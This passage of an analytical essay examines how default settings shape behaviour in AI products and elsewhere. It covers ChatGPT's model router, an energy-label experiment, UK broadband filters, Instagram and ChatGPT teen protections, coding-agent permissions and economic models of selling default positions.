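The July figures are more useful for showing who chooses. About 9 per cent of active users picked a model by hand at least once. They sent an average of 16.9 messages each, compared with 4.3 for everyone else, and accounted for 28 per cent of all messages. But people picked the model for only 13 per cent of messages overall, so even those who sometimes chose left it to the router more than half the time:

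13 ÷ 28 ≈ 46 per cent of their messages used a model they had picked

People seem to be choosing models by task. They might pick a particular model for difficult code and let the router handle a quick question. They may also have tried the menu once and then forgotten about it. Heavy users have more chances to use the menu, so the figures don't prove that choosing a model makes people use the app more.

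Anuma's users are also unusual. They need a digital wallet to sign up and mostly use phones, and the company warns against treating them as typical of the market. Anuma also has a product to promote. It claims that most ChatGPT users leave ChatGPT on automatic routing, but according to OpenAI's record, free users had lost automatic routing seven months earlier.

#### Developers

Developers who use OpenAI's API normally have to name a model in their code, so they actively choose one at least once. They can test several models on the same task and compare quality, speed and price. OpenAI released GPT-4.1, which is especially good at coding, to developers in April 2025. It was so popular with them that OpenAI added it to ChatGPT's menu for paying users a month later.

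That popularity is evidence that many developers compare models, but not that they keep comparing them. A program keeps using the model named in its code until someone edits the code or OpenAI withdraws the model. A developer who chose carefully in 2025 could therefore show as much inertia in 2026 as someone who never opened ChatGPT's menu.

Some developer tools also have a default model. In September 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 for programming, the default in its coding tool Codex for cloud tasks and code review. It was optional for work on a developer's own computer. Comparing the model's share of use in the two settings would give a rough idea of the default's effect, since the tasks differ, but OpenAI's notes don't include those figures.

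Many people who use ChatGPT through an employer have less choice of model. Administrators can decide which models staff may use, and in March 2026 OpenAI let large organisations set the router to use a smaller reasoning model, GPT-5.4 mini. In a company that chose this setting, heavy use of the smaller model would reflect the administrator's decision rather than staff preferences.

#### When the model behind a setting changes

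A company can change what an option does even after a user has picked it by hand. In September 2025, OpenAI let paying users choose how long GPT-5 reasoned before answering, and made "Standard" the default in place of the longer "Extended". It then shortened Standard twice, in January and February 2026, saying that users preferred faster responses. People who had left the setting on Standard got less reasoning, though the option's name stayed the same.

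During the first of those changes, OpenAI also shortened Extended by mistake and did not correct the error until 4 February. For more than three weeks, people who had chosen more reasoning got less of it than before. If they disliked the answers and moved to another model, a count of model choices would have recorded a change in the product as a change in preference.

The opposite can happen when OpenAI releases a new model. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, paying users who had selected "Latest" moved to GPT-6 automatically in October 2026, while those who had selected GPT-5.6 Sol by name stayed on it. So someone who had chosen GPT-5.6 Sol because it was the best available could have ended up with an older model than someone who had never looked at the menu. A study that counted everyone on GPT-6 as having chosen it would mistake the second person's default for a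 choice.

Even users who wanted to know which model they had could struggle to find out. In October, that help page still listed GPT-5.6 Luna as the model for free users, while OpenAI's release notes said GPT-6 Luna was coming to them.

### An experiment with energy labels

*Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?* (Klesel and Messer, 2026) reports a randomised experiment on how people respond to one kind of information about the models on offer, something OpenAI's changes can't show. It analysed the choices of 365 working adults in Britain, who each had to pick one of two chatbots before using it. Neither was preselected, so the experiment measured active choice rather than a default effect.

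The control group of 192 people saw only star ratings for performance, with five stars for one model and three for the other. The other 173 people also saw an energy grade for each model, styled like the European labels on fridges and washing machines. The five-star model got an F and the three-star model a B. Only 4.7 per cent of the control group chose the three-star model, compared with 39.3 per cent of those who saw the energy grades. The grades therefore raised the three-star model's share by about 35 percentage points.

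Klesel and Messer also report that the label multiplied the odds of choosing the efficient model by more than 12. Odds are the number of people who choose an option divided by the number who don't. The share of people who chose the efficient model was about eight times as high with the label.

The starting share was low partly because of the design. The control group saw two free models that apparently differed only in quality, so they had almost no reason to choose the worse one. In real products, a smaller model is often faster or comes with a higher usage limit, so more people might choose it even without an energy label. The participants were also doing a short task with little at stake. Someone asking about a legal problem might care less about the energy grade.

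Both options in the experiment secretly ran GPT-4o mini, so nobody moved to a smaller model, and the researchers could test whether people would judge identical software differently. Among those who saw the energy grades, median satisfaction was 5.33 for people who had chosen the "efficient" model and 6.00 for those who had chosen the other. Median quality scores were 5.00 and 5.33. The two groups sent similar numbers of messages, of similar length.

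Klesel and Messer call this a placebo effect, in which people perceived a model as weaker because they expected it to be. This explanation is reasonable, but the study randomised only who saw the label. People chose their own model, and those willing to give up two stars to save energy may have been less enthusiastic about AI to begin with. Randomly assigning people to the three-star or five-star description would have distinguished between the two explanations.

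The researchers suggest that companies could make the smaller model the default, but they didn't test this. If low expectations caused the dissatisfaction, people who got the smaller model without seeing a three-star rating might be happier with it than the participants were. They would also be using an actually weaker model, which this experiment deliberately avoided. OpenAI's free users have been in roughly that position since December 2025, with a fast, cheap model as their default and a better one available on request. Their satisfaction would be a useful comparison, particularly on questions where reasoning matters.

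## Safety and privacy settings that are on from the start

Some of the people covered by a protective setting would rather not have it, whereas someone choosing between two AI models usually wants whichever works better. A parent may want a filter that a teenager wants removed, and a company may earn more when a privacy setting is off. The share of people who keep such a setting is therefore hard to interpret without knowing who turned it off and whether everyone else was free to do the same.

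### British broadband filters

In 2013 the British government got the country's four largest internet providers to offer new customers a filter that blocks adult material on the whole home connection. Customers would have to answer a question about it when they signed up. The providers agreed to preselect the filter, so anyone who just clicked "next" would get it, according to the government's *Parents unaware of internet filters says report*.

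In July 2014 Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, found that only 5 per cent of new BT customers had accepted the filter, along with 8 per cent at Sky and 4 per cent at Virgin Media. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Netizens Unmoved by ISP-level Porn Filters* reported the figures. If the box really was ticked in advance, more than nine in ten new customers unticked it, which would be a very large failure for a default.

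But the providers may not all have asked in the same way. TalkTalk attributed its higher take-up to a pre-ticked box, according to a BBC report stored by News Sniffer, but that would not explain the difference if its competitors had pre-ticked theirs too. ITPro's *Just one in seven households use porn filters* explains that only 35 per cent of Virgin's new customers got the question, because the engineers who installed the broadband often clicked past it. If Virgin's 4 per cent counts every new customer, take-up among those who saw the question was about 11 per cent.

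Sky's experience with long-standing customers is more informative. In January 2015 it emailed people who had joined before the filter existed and hadn't decided whether to use it. If they didn't reply, Sky switched the filter on, then let the account holder change the setting the first time someone tried to open a blocked site. Citing Ofcom's report, Sky (2015) said that 62 per cent of the customers it contacted now used parental controls, and another 8 per cent had some other form of filtering, such as protection against malicious software. Take-up was between 5 and 10 per cent at the other big providers, which had only asked customers to decide.

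The gap of more than 50 percentage points is about as large as the effect Madrian and Shea found on pension plan enrolment. The gap is between customers of different companies, but Sky's customers don't seem to have been unusually keen on filters. When Sky had earlier emailed them to ask whether they wanted one, under 5 per cent engaged, according to an earlier Sky update (2015).

Even so, 38 per cent of the people Sky contacted ended up without parental controls, a far higher share than opted out of the pension plans. People notice a broadband filter when it blocks a site, and Sky then offered to turn it off. But a household where nobody tried to open a blocked site might never have been reminded of the filter. Some of the 62 per cent who ended up with controls presumably had no children to protect.

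Ofcom's surveys of parents avoid that last problem. Among parents of children aged 5 to 15, use of these filters rose from 21 per cent in 2014 to 26 per cent in 2015, according to ISPreview's *UK Home Broadband ISP Users Shun Adult Internet Content Filters* (2015). It had reached 37 per cent by 2017, according to ISPreview's *Ofcom Reveals UK Attitudes Toward Network Level Filtering by ISPs* (2017). Sky began switching the filter on for all new customers in July 2016, which may explain some of the later rise. But the surveys could miss parents who had not noticed that their provider had turned on a filter, since only 57 per cent of parents in 2015 knew such filters existed.

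Sky thought people ignored the question because they were in a hurry or distrusted pop-ups. The parents Ofcom surveyed gave other reasons for not using a filter. About half preferred to talk to their children and supervise them in other ways, and four in ten trusted their children to be sensible. Turning the filter on by default would change what the hurried parents use, but some of the parents who had chosen not to use one would presumably turn it off.

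### Instagram's break reminders and Teen Accounts

Meta's Instagram launched a reminder called Take a Break in December 2021. It prompted people to pause after scrolling for a while, but teenagers had to turn it on themselves. Adam Mosseri, who runs Instagram, wrote at the time that more than 90 per cent of teens who set the reminders kept them on, but he didn't say how many had set them.

The answer came out in August 2026, at a trial in which four American states accused Meta of misleading the public about how addictive its apps are. George Volichenko, a former Meta data scientist, testified that roughly 2 in every 1,000 teenage users took up the feature, according to The Next Web's *Meta refused to switch a teen safety tool on by default*. Internal documents put the figure at 1.8 per cent, and at 8.7 per cent for Quiet Mode, which silences notifications at night, according to SBS's *Meta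 touted its teen safety tool*. The two figures for Take a Break may count different things, such as taking a break and merely switching the reminder on. Even using the higher one, 90 per cent retention would mean that the reminder stayed on for only

0.90 × 1.8 ≈ 1.6 per cent of teenagers

Meta's lawyer pointed out that even the lower figure amounts to hundreds of thousands of people. That is a fair reply to the claim that the feature helped nobody, but it doesn't make the 90 per cent figure any more informative about teenagers in general.

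Volichenko's team had argued for turning the reminder on automatically for younger teens. *Kid safety trial hears Instagram chief's frustration over safety feature* (Ortutay, 2026) reports his testimony that they didn't get approval because "the tradeoff to core metrics was not desirable". Those metrics measured how long and how often people used the app. Meta evidently expected a default to reach many more teenagers than a menu option would. As with Google's payments to Apple, though, this is evidence of what the company expected and doesn't measure the default's effect.

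In September 2024, Meta's *Introducing Instagram Teen Accounts* announced that teenagers' accounts would be private and have other protections from the start. Teenagers under 16 would need a parent's permission to loosen them. According to Meta's *Understanding the Lawsuits Regarding Social Media and Teen Mental Health*, 97 per cent of 13- to 15-year-olds in the United States have kept the restrictions since then.

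Meta's 97 per cent figure doesn't measure how strongly teenagers stick with a default, because the teenagers it covers couldn't change the settings without a parent's permission. Some may never have wanted to, while others may have asked and been refused, or not dared to ask. The share of 16- and 17-year-olds who kept the restrictions would be a better measure, since they had more freedom to change the settings, but Meta's figure doesn't cover them.

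In October 2025 Meta also put teenagers into a content setting inspired by film ratings for ages 13 and over. By June 2026, nine out of ten had stayed in it, according to Meta's *New 13+ Content Settings for Teen Accounts Expanding Globally* (2026). Teenagers under 18 need a parent's permission to choose a looser setting, but parents can choose a stricter one, so some of the other tenth may have more protection than the default.

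| Protection | What the person had to do | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Sky filter, earlier email | Turn it on | Under 5% engaged |
| Sky filter, 2015 rollout | Turn it off | 62% had parental controls |
| Instagram Take a Break, before 2024 | Turn it on | 0.2% or 1.8% used it |
| Instagram Quiet Mode, before 2024 | Turn it on | 8.7% used it |
| Teen Accounts, US, ages 13–15 | Get a parent's permission to loosen it | 97% kept it |
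| 13+ content setting | Get a parent's permission to loosen it | About 90% stayed in it |

Only the Sky rollout in this table comes close to showing how many people keep a protection they can freely remove.

### Apple's tracking prompt

Since April 2021, Apple has required iPhone apps to ask before tracking someone's activity across other companies' apps and websites. The user must choose either to allow tracking or to ask the app not to track. Before that, advertisers could use the phone's advertising identifier unless its owner had found and turned on the setting that limited this.

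A fall in tracking after April 2021 would therefore show the effect of asking people to choose, not how many would keep a protective default. The wording probably matters too, since fewer people might agree when an app asks to "track" them than when it asks whether they want more relevant advertisements.

Consent rates also depend on who is counted. An iPhone owner can turn off all tracking requests at once, and apps are then refused automatically without showing the prompt. Suppose 20 out of 100 owners do this, and 32 of the other 80 allow an app to track them. The app's maker could correctly report that 40 per cent of people who saw the prompt agreed, although only 32 per cent of all owners did. The first figure would leave out the people who object most strongly.

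### When the people who matter most turn it off

A person who allows tracking mostly gives up their own privacy, but some settings protect other people. For example, a setting that stops an image generator from making a fake nude picture of a classmate protects the classmate, who can't change the user's settings. The users most likely to turn it off include those it is meant to stop.

This invented example shows how that affects a retention rate. An app with 1,000 users turns on a filter for everyone and lets them turn it off. Fifty of the users would misuse the app without the filter.

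| | Keep the filter | Remove it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People the filter is meant to restrain | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Everyone else | 940 | 10 | 950 |
| All users | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |

The filter restrains only 10 of the 50 people it was built for, even though the company could report that 95 per cent of users kept it. If those 50 would all have done the same amount of harm, the filter prevents at most a fifth of that harm. The other 940 people who kept it weren't going to misuse the app anyway.

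The result depends on how many people the filter was meant to restrain. If there had been 400 of them and only 40 removed it, it would still restrain 90 per cent of them. To know whether a protection works, a company therefore needs to estimate what share of the people who pose the risk keep it on, which is much harder than counting how many users overall do. Mozilla had a milder version of this problem in its Bing test, where the people who went back to Google did far more of the searching than those who stayed with Bing.

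Selection can also work the other way. If most of the people who turned off Sky's filter lived alone or had grown-up children, the filter could still have covered nearly all the children, even though 38 per cent of households turned it off. People often turn off a setting meant to protect them because they don't need it. The retention rate alone therefore doesn't show how well the setting protects those who need it.

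A teenager's content filter is harder to classify. The parent sees it as protecting the teenager, who may see it as a restriction. Teenagers looking for harmful material have the most reason to remove the filter, so the selection problem could be as serious as in the example, even though the person at risk is the user.

### ChatGPT's protections for teenagers

OpenAI launched parental controls for ChatGPT on 29 September 2025, a month after the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide sued the company. Teenagers could turn the controls off, according to Axios' *How OpenAI's new ChatGPT parental controls work* (2025). To link accounts, one family member had to invite the other, who had to accept, according to OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls*. Either can still unlink the accounts at any time, but the parent is notified if the teenager does.

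OpenAI does not appear to have published how many families have linked accounts, but surveys suggest that many haven't. Pew Research Center (2026) found in February that 51 per cent of American parents of teenagers said their teen used chatbots, while about three in ten weren't sure. Parents who don't know that their child uses ChatGPT have little reason to send an invitation.

About half of American parents use the parental controls on tablets and 47 per cent use those on smartphones, according to the Family Online Safety Institute's *Parental Controls for Online Safety are Underutilized, New Study Finds* (2025). ChatGPT's controls cover only one app and need the teenager's agreement, so fewer parents probably use them. Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, testified that he couldn't recall Meta ever disclosing what share of teen accounts had parental controls turned on.

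Families that set up controls also differ from those that don't, which makes it hard to measure what the controls achieve. A Meta study found no link between parental supervision and how attentive teenagers were to their own social media use, according to The Express Tribune (2026). Supervision may do little, or parents may supervise more closely when a teenager is already struggling, which would hide a benefit.

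#### Turning protections on by age

On 18 August 2026 OpenAI announced ChatGPT for Teens, which doesn't need a parent to turn it on. OpenAI applies it to any account that it knows or suspects belongs to someone aged 13 to 17. It includes a sensitive-content filter that the teenager can't turn off, although a parent with a linked account may be able to, according to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*. The institute is part of Common Sense Media, an American charity that reviews technology for families.

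Teenagers can't turn the filter off, so nearly all those ChatGPT recognises as teenagers will have it. The institute's tests suggest that the bigger problem is recognising them. Its testers spent a week using accounts registered to adults and sent about 1,000 prompts containing hints that they were children, such as questions about puberty and middle-school homework. ChatGPT never moved them to the teen version, even after they repeatedly wrote that they were 13 (Fowler, 2026, *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*).

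OpenAI's system also uses the age of the account and the times of day when someone is active, and the testers may not have imitated a real teenager's patterns. A real account with months of history might be easier to classify. But a teenager who enters a false birth date could apparently go at least a week without the protections.

How much a filter protects teenagers depends on recognition, retention and how well the filter works:

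protection = share recognised × share who keep the filter × share of harmful content it blocks

In an invented example, a service recognises 80 per cent of its teenage users, 97 per cent of those keep the filter on, and the filter blocks 70 per cent of the harmful content they would otherwise see. Across all teenagers, the filter would then block about 54 per cent of that content. Locking the filter on for recognised teenagers would raise this to 56 per cent, while recognising every teenager, without locking the filter, would raise it to 68 per cent. The calculation assumes that teenagers who avoid the filter are at no greater risk than others, which is probably too optimistic.

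Parents can schedule Study Hours, when ChatGPT is supposed to guide students through a problem instead of answering it, but the institute found that students could leave this mode by deleting the "@study" prefix from their message. It also found that alerts to parents were unreliable. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) reported that OpenAI disputed the findings and defended its account-linking process. OpenAI also disclosed that alerts can take several hours to start working on newly linked accounts. Fowler, who took part in the project, replied that the testers had seen failures well after that.

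For prompts that the institute's clinical reviewers thought called for a crisis resource, ChatGPT named a hotline in 33 per cent of replies before the launch and 23 per cent afterwards. A teenager can therefore have every protection switched on and still get a poor answer in a crisis. ChatGPT did encourage teenagers to talk to a trusted adult more often after the launch. OpenAI also changed the default model for free users that August, so the new teen settings may not have caused either change.

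### Chats used as training data

A parent who links accounts and changes nothing accepts a mix of default settings. The table lists some of them, taken from OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*.

| Setting on a linked teen's account | Default |
|---|---|
| Reduce sensitive content | On |
| Use the teen's conversations to help improve OpenAI's models | On |
| Let code that ChatGPT runs connect to the internet | On |
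| Let ChatGPT visit public websites in its own browser | On |
| Quiet hours, when the teen can't use ChatGPT | Off |

The training setting allows conversations to be used by default, so parents who overlook it leave their family with less privacy. OpenAI's list doesn't include how many parents switch it off. They have no obvious prompt to do so, because ChatGPT answers just as well either way and nothing visible happens when a conversation becomes training data. By contrast, a filter that blocks a harmless page annoys people into opening the settings.

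Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) found that 71 per cent of 1,204 Americans aged 9 to 17, surveyed in March 2026, correctly answered that chatbots might use what people tell them for training. Most of those chose "probably true" rather than "definitely true", so some were likely guessing. The question also didn't test whether they knew that the setting could be changed, or who could change it. On a linked account, only the parent can.

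If most accounts leave the training setting on, their users may be indifferent, may want to help improve the product, or may never have seen the setting. Asking every user to choose would separate those who had never seen it from the rest, but users' answers would also depend on the wording. OpenAI calls the setting "Improve the model for everyone", which makes leaving it on sound generous.

### Coding agents and approval by habit

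A coding agent is an AI system that edits files and runs commands on a person's behalf. Its permission settings determine what it can do without asking. An agent may ask before every command, run commands from an approved list, or do everything on its own. These settings protect other people as well as the user's files, since an agent with internet access can send out confidential data or damage someone else's system.

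Turning off internet access for code that ChatGPT runs doesn't turn off its search, plugins, connected apps or built-in browser. A parent or administrator could turn off that setting, leave the others at their defaults and wrongly believe that ChatGPT could no longer reach the internet.

When an agent stops to ask permission, the user has to make an active choice. But an agent may ask dozens of times in an afternoon, and nearly all the requests are harmless. People can get used to approving them without reading, so adding more prompts may make each one less effective. The broadband filters had a similar problem when customers dismissed the pop-ups and Virgin's engineers skipped the question for them.

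The share of requests that people approve can't show whether they are paying attention. Suppose an agent makes 200 requests in a week and one of them would delete something important. A careful user who reads all 200 and refuses only that one has an approval rate of 99.5 per cent, almost the same as the 100 per cent of a careless user who approves everything, including the deletion. To tell such users apart, researchers could plant harmful requests in a safe test environment and count how many people refuse them.

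Many agents also let people approve all future requests of a certain kind. This replaces repeated active choices with a default the person has set, which they may have done after careful thought or because they were tired of the interruptions. The permission can outlast the task they had in mind, and someone counting settings later couldn't tell which reason led to it.

### Locked settings, evasion and false alarms

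A company can lock a protection if the people who most need it are the ones who turn it off. Meta took a step toward this in August 2026, when it reached an agreement with 52 attorneys general from American states and territories. If a judge approves the agreement, teenagers will get a two-hour daily limit across Facebook and Instagram that they can't turn off without a parent's permission, according to Meta (2026). The record of Take a Break suggests that most teenagers probably wouldn't have chosen such a limit.

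But locking a protection gives people who dislike it a reason to look for a way round it. They can lie about their age, open a second account or use a different product. Meta says that teenagers who face restrictions on one app "simply move to another". Meta has an interest in making this claim because it wants YouTube and TikTok to adopt the same rules, but the concern is reasonable and applies to chatbots too.

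Few British children admitted to getting round their family's broadband filter. In Ofcom's 2015 research, one in ten 12- to 15-year-olds said they knew how to disable a filter or control. Six per cent said they knew how to use a proxy site or a virtual private network, which can get past a filter, but only 1 per cent admitted having used either. Children may not answer such questions honestly, especially with a parent nearby. A quarter of parents who used a provider's filter thought their child could get round it.

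Even 1 per cent could matter if those were the children at greatest risk. But many children come across harmful material without looking for it, and a filter can protect them even if it is easy to bypass. Evasion matters more when a protection is meant to stop deliberate misuse, because the people it targets are trying to get past it.

Filtering mistakes affect people who aren't trying to get around the filter. The British filters wrongly blocked some sites that helped victims of abuse and people who self-harmed, according to ISPreview. Site owners had no dedicated way to check how a provider had classified them and had to contact each provider separately to correct a mistake, according to Silicon UK's *Ofcom Reports On Successful Implementation Of 'Porn Filters'*. An account holder who noticed an error could turn the filter off, but that also removed the useful blocking, and a child looking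 for help might not have wanted to ask the account holder to do it.

ChatGPT's age system can make a similar error by putting adults in the teen version, which they can leave only by verifying their age. OpenAI could recognise more teenagers by having the system classify users as under 18 on weaker evidence, but it would then misplace more adults. Suppose 100 of 1,000 users are teenagers, and the system correctly identifies 90 of them but also flags 5 per cent of the 900 adults. The teen version would have 90 teenagers and 45 adults, so a third of its users would be there by mistake. Some of those adults would verify their age, but others might switch to a competitor.

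## How far the evidence should guide the choice of AI defaults

Evidence about how people respond to defaults can't by itself tell a company which AI model to preset, or tell a government whether to intervene. That takes an argument about what is good for users, which usually runs like this:

1. Many users keep what they are given.
2. The options differ in ways that matter to them.
3. Whoever sets the default can tell which option is better for users.
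4. So whoever sets the default should choose it for users' benefit, and regulators may need to make sure of that.

### Do AI users keep what they are given?

The record of AI assistants is the best reason to doubt that defaults matter much for them. Microsoft put Copilot in front of hundreds of millions of people, yet few paying AI users turn to it first, and Recon Analytics found that people often change their main assistant. If people switch this easily, a device maker's choice of preset assistant may hardly matter.

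But that evidence concerns assistants, which companies advertise heavily and anyone can install in a minute. The model inside an assistant is much less visible. Few free ChatGPT users tried a reasoning model before OpenAI introduced its router, though partly because their access was limited. Background settings, such as whether a company can train on conversations, are even less visible. The premise is therefore more plausible for models and background settings than for assistants.

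The argument also needs rewording because it depends on the default having a large effect on what people use, not just on many people keeping the default. Researchers do not appear to have measured that effect for an AI model by randomly assigning defaults.

### Do the options differ enough to matter?

For many everyday requests, such as rewriting an email, most people probably couldn't tell one good model's answer from another's. In Klesel and Messer's experiment, people who had chosen differently labelled chatbots rated them differently even though both ran the same model. If users can't see a difference, they may lose little by getting the "wrong" default.

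People given a worse default may lose a lot, because they often can't see a difference that matters. A wrong answer about a drug dose can read as smoothly as a right one, and the person who acts on it is the one harmed. The harder problem is that the better option for one person may be worse for another. A student checking a proof may be willing to wait a minute for a careful answer, while someone asking for a synonym won't.

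### Can whoever sets the default tell which option is better?

An AI company knows more about its models than anyone else, but it may profit from defaults that are worse for users. A cheaper model lowers its costs, and a setting that keeps people in the app longer may raise its revenue. A regulator has less of a conflict of interest, but it knows less and acts slowly. OpenAI has changed ChatGPT's default model so often since August 2025 that a rule naming a particular model could be out of date before it took effect. A default meant to help users can also turn out badly, as when OpenAI introduced its router to give more people better answers and daily use reportedly fell.

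Still, somebody has to decide what happens when a user does nothing. Even with active choice, a designer decides which options to list and in what order. So the premise requires only that the company judge better than a new user would, not that it be right about everyone. In *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions*, a 2009 paper on pension plans, Carroll, Choi and colleagues argue that defaults suit decisions where the planner knows more than people do about what is best for them. Choosing between two unfamiliar AI models is often such a decision.

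A company can also test its choice of default by assigning different defaults to small random groups of users, as Mozilla did with Firefox. The results will help users only if the company measures something users care about, such as how often they have to correct an answer. A regulator could require companies to publish those results but leave the choice of model to them.

Even if all three premises hold, they don't automatically justify regulation, because a company with bad defaults should lose customers to one with better defaults. But competition corrects only the faults that customers notice, so the case for regulation is strongest where users can't see what a setting does and the company benefits from a bad default.

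### When to preset an option and when to ask

Carroll and colleagues set out a theory of which arrangement is best when people differ. In their model, an employee starts at a default savings rate and would be better off at another. Changing it takes time, and the cost of that time varies from day to day, so it can be sensible to wait for a quiet afternoon. But the employee may also be present-biased, which means giving today's costs extra weight compared with everything that comes later. Such a person can keep waiting for a better day long after it has stopped being sensible. A simplified version of the rule is that they act today only if

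c < β × G

where c is the effort of changing today, G is the future gain from doing so, and β is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks as present bias grows. With a β of 0.5, someone who would gain $10 from changing a setting does it only when the effort feels like less than $5. Carroll and colleagues judge each arrangement by what the employee would want without present bias, so they would count a failure to act at a cost of $7 as a mistake.

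If most people would do best with the same option, it is best to make that option the default. If their best options differ widely and they tend to delay, it is better to require a choice, because any single default will be wrong for many people who will be slow to leave it. The case for a default is stronger when people don't understand the options, because they may choose badly if they have to choose. Carroll and colleagues therefore think requiring a choice suits savings rates better than investment funds.

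A third possibility is a default that people are meant to leave. In *Passive Decisions and Potent Defaults*, Choi, Laibson and colleagues find that the best default is sometimes far from what most people want, because procrastinators will then leave it sooner. The danger is that some people stay anyway, as lower-paid staff tended to do at the British company with the 12 per cent pension default. Software can use a gentler version, in which a reasonable default expires after a week or two and the user then has to choose. Allcott and colleagues simulated this approach with two weeks of Bing followed by a choice screen.

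| What users are like | Arrangement likely to suit them | Possible AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Most would do best with the same option | A common default | Asking before an agent deletes files |
| They differ widely, know what they want and tend to delay | Active choice | Whether an assistant remembers past chats |
| They differ widely but can't judge without trying | A temporary default, then a choice | How long a model reasons before it answers |

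The 2009 paper's evidence for active choice comes from a large American financial company. Until November 1997, the company gave new employees 30 days to return a form saying whether they wanted to join the pension plan, and only about 5 per cent didn't return it. It then switched to a telephone system that left people out of the plan unless they called to join. After three months in the job, 69 per cent of those who'd had to choose were in the plan, compared with 41 per cent of those hired a year later.

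That gap of 28 percentage points narrowed to 17 after two years and to 5 after three and a half, so requiring a choice mostly made people join sooner. There was no sign that the deadline made them choose carelessly. If anything, their savings rates were slightly more predictable from their pay, age and other characteristics. But the company switched from paper to telephone at the same time, so Carroll and colleagues couldn't separate the two effects. The form also came in a packet with other, legally required forms, so people may have paid it more attention than they would a pop-up in a new app.

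### A fast model or an accurate one

Suppose a company has to preset either a fast, cheap model or a slower, more accurate one. The numbers here are invented, since companies do not appear to publish the ones they would need. The fast model gets 10 per cent of answers wrong. The accurate model gets 5 per cent wrong but takes 30 seconds longer. It is the better choice for a question if

(difference in error rates) × (cost of a wrong answer) > (extra wait) × (value of time)

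If people value their time at $12 an hour, 30 seconds is worth 10 cents. The accurate model is then worth the wait if a wrong answer would cost the user more than $2.

Suppose 100 users each ask one question. A wrong answer would cost 80 low-stakes users 50 cents each and 20 high-stakes users $10 each. A low-stakes user is 7.5 cents worse off with the accurate model than with the fast one, because the extra wait costs 10 cents and the lower error rate saves only 2.5. A high-stakes user is 40 cents worse off with the fast model. The table shows the total losses.

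| Arrangement | High-stakes users with the fast model | Low-stakes users with the accurate model | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast default, nobody changes it | 20 | 0 | $8.00 |
| Accurate default, nobody changes it | 0 | 80 | $6.00 |
| Fast default, half of high-stakes users change it | 10 | 0 | $4.00 |
| Accurate default, a quarter of low-stakes users change it | 0 | 60 | $4.50 |
| Active choice, 30% choose wrongly | 6 | 24 | $4.20 |
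| Active choice, 10% choose wrongly | 2 | 8 | $1.40 |

If nobody changes the default, the accurate model is the better choice even though four fifths of users would be better off with the fast one, because the minority has much more to lose. A company that presets what most users prefer would therefore choose the wrong model. But if half of the high-stakes users switch and only a quarter of the low-stakes users do, the fast model becomes the better default. The best default therefore depends on who leaves it as well as on what people need, and an overall retention rate doesn't show who leaves.

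High-stakes users might not often switch from a fast default to a slower, more accurate model, because people notice a 30-second wait at once but may never discover that an answer was wrong. A temporary default followed by a choice could mislead them for the same reason. Two weeks with each model would teach users much more about speed than about accuracy, so too many might pick the fast one. Showing them a few answers that the fast model got wrong would help.

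In this example, active choice works very well if only 10 per cent of users choose wrongly, but if 30 per cent do, it is slightly worse than the fast default with some switching. The table leaves out the effort of choosing, which would be small if people chose once and then asked hundreds of questions.

Real users also ask both kinds of question, so neither model suits them all the time. A router can do better by choosing a model for each question. If 20 questions in 100 are high-stakes, and the router sends four of those to the fast model and eight of the other 80 to the accurate one, the loss is $2.20, which is lower than with either fixed default. But a router won't always identify high-stakes questions correctly. A question about mixing two cleaning products may look trivial, so users still need a way to ask for the accurate model.

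The company's own costs can change the result too. If each answer from the accurate model costs 3 cents more to produce, and nobody changes the default, the total loss becomes $7.40 with the fast default and $8.40 with the accurate one. The fast default could then be better overall, though its errors would still hurt high-stakes users. A company's choice of the cheaper model therefore doesn't by itself show that it chose badly.

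### What happens when companies bid for the default

The example assumes that whoever picks the default wants to serve users. But device makers often sell the default position. Bhargava, Kramer and Wipusinawan (2025) expect preset defaults to spread to language models and chatbots. Chen and Schwartz model the sale of a default position in *The Counterintuitive Economics of Default Positions*.

Two companies offer products that differ only in quality. Each decides how much to demand from users, whether in money, exposure to intrusive advertising or personal data. A device maker makes the higher bidder's product the default. Users can switch, but switching is harder for some than for others.

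The most that company A will bid is its profit with the default minus its profit if company B has it. B works out its limit in the same way. A therefore wins if

(A's profit + B's profit, with A as default) > (A's profit + B's profit, with B as default)

When two companies compete for the default, it goes to the one whose win would give them the higher combined profit. Users' interests affect the outcome only through their willingness to switch.

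The table shows an invented case in which A's product is worth $1 more to users than B's, switching costs are spread evenly between $0 and $10, and each dollar of annoyance to a user earns the company a dollar. The last column is charges plus switching costs, minus the extra $1 of value that A's users get.

| Arrangement | A's charge | B's charge | A's share | Combined revenue per user | Average net cost to a user |
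|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A is the default | $7.00 | $3.00 | 70% | $5.80 | $5.55 |
| B is the default | $3.67 | $6.33 | 37% | $5.36 | $5.66 |
| Each is the default for half of users | $10.33 | $9.67 | 52% | $10.01 | $9.50 |
| Choice screen | $1.00 | $0 | 100% | $1.00 | $0 |

A would bid up to $3.56 per user and B up to $3.11, so A, the better product, wins. But A then charges so much that its users are worse off than they would be with B, before counting the cost of switching. A gives up the 30 per cent of users who find switching easy and earns more from the rest. Chen and Schwartz show that the weaker product can win the bidding if enough people have low switching costs. They also find that if people with high switching costs are more common, users would do better with the weaker product as the default.

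Splitting the default has the worst result for users, even though it looks fair. Each company then has users who find it hard to leave, so both can charge more. A choice screen removes the switching cost, so A can charge no more than its $1 advantage in quality without losing everyone to B.

These results depend on strong assumptions. Users in the model know exactly how good each product is and want the same things. In reality, many Google users underrated Bing, and some people will accept slightly worse answers for more privacy. The model also holds quality fixed. If a product improves as more people use it, splitting the default could eventually help users by making the weaker company a stronger competitor. A choice screen could have the opposite effect, because the weaker company can't learn from users who pick the leader. Chen and Schwartz think the right policy depends largely on how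 important this learning is. In search, Allcott and colleagues estimated that giving Bing all of Google's data would improve Bing's results only slightly.

Hovenkamp is more favourable to a limited split of defaults. In his model, making a smaller search engine the default on a single browser leads the leading one to treat its users better on every browser, which can leave users better off overall. He therefore doubts that choice screens should replace defaults everywhere. Chen and Schwartz object that he assumes everyone finds it equally hard to switch. This matters because, in their model, companies profit from the people who find it hardest.

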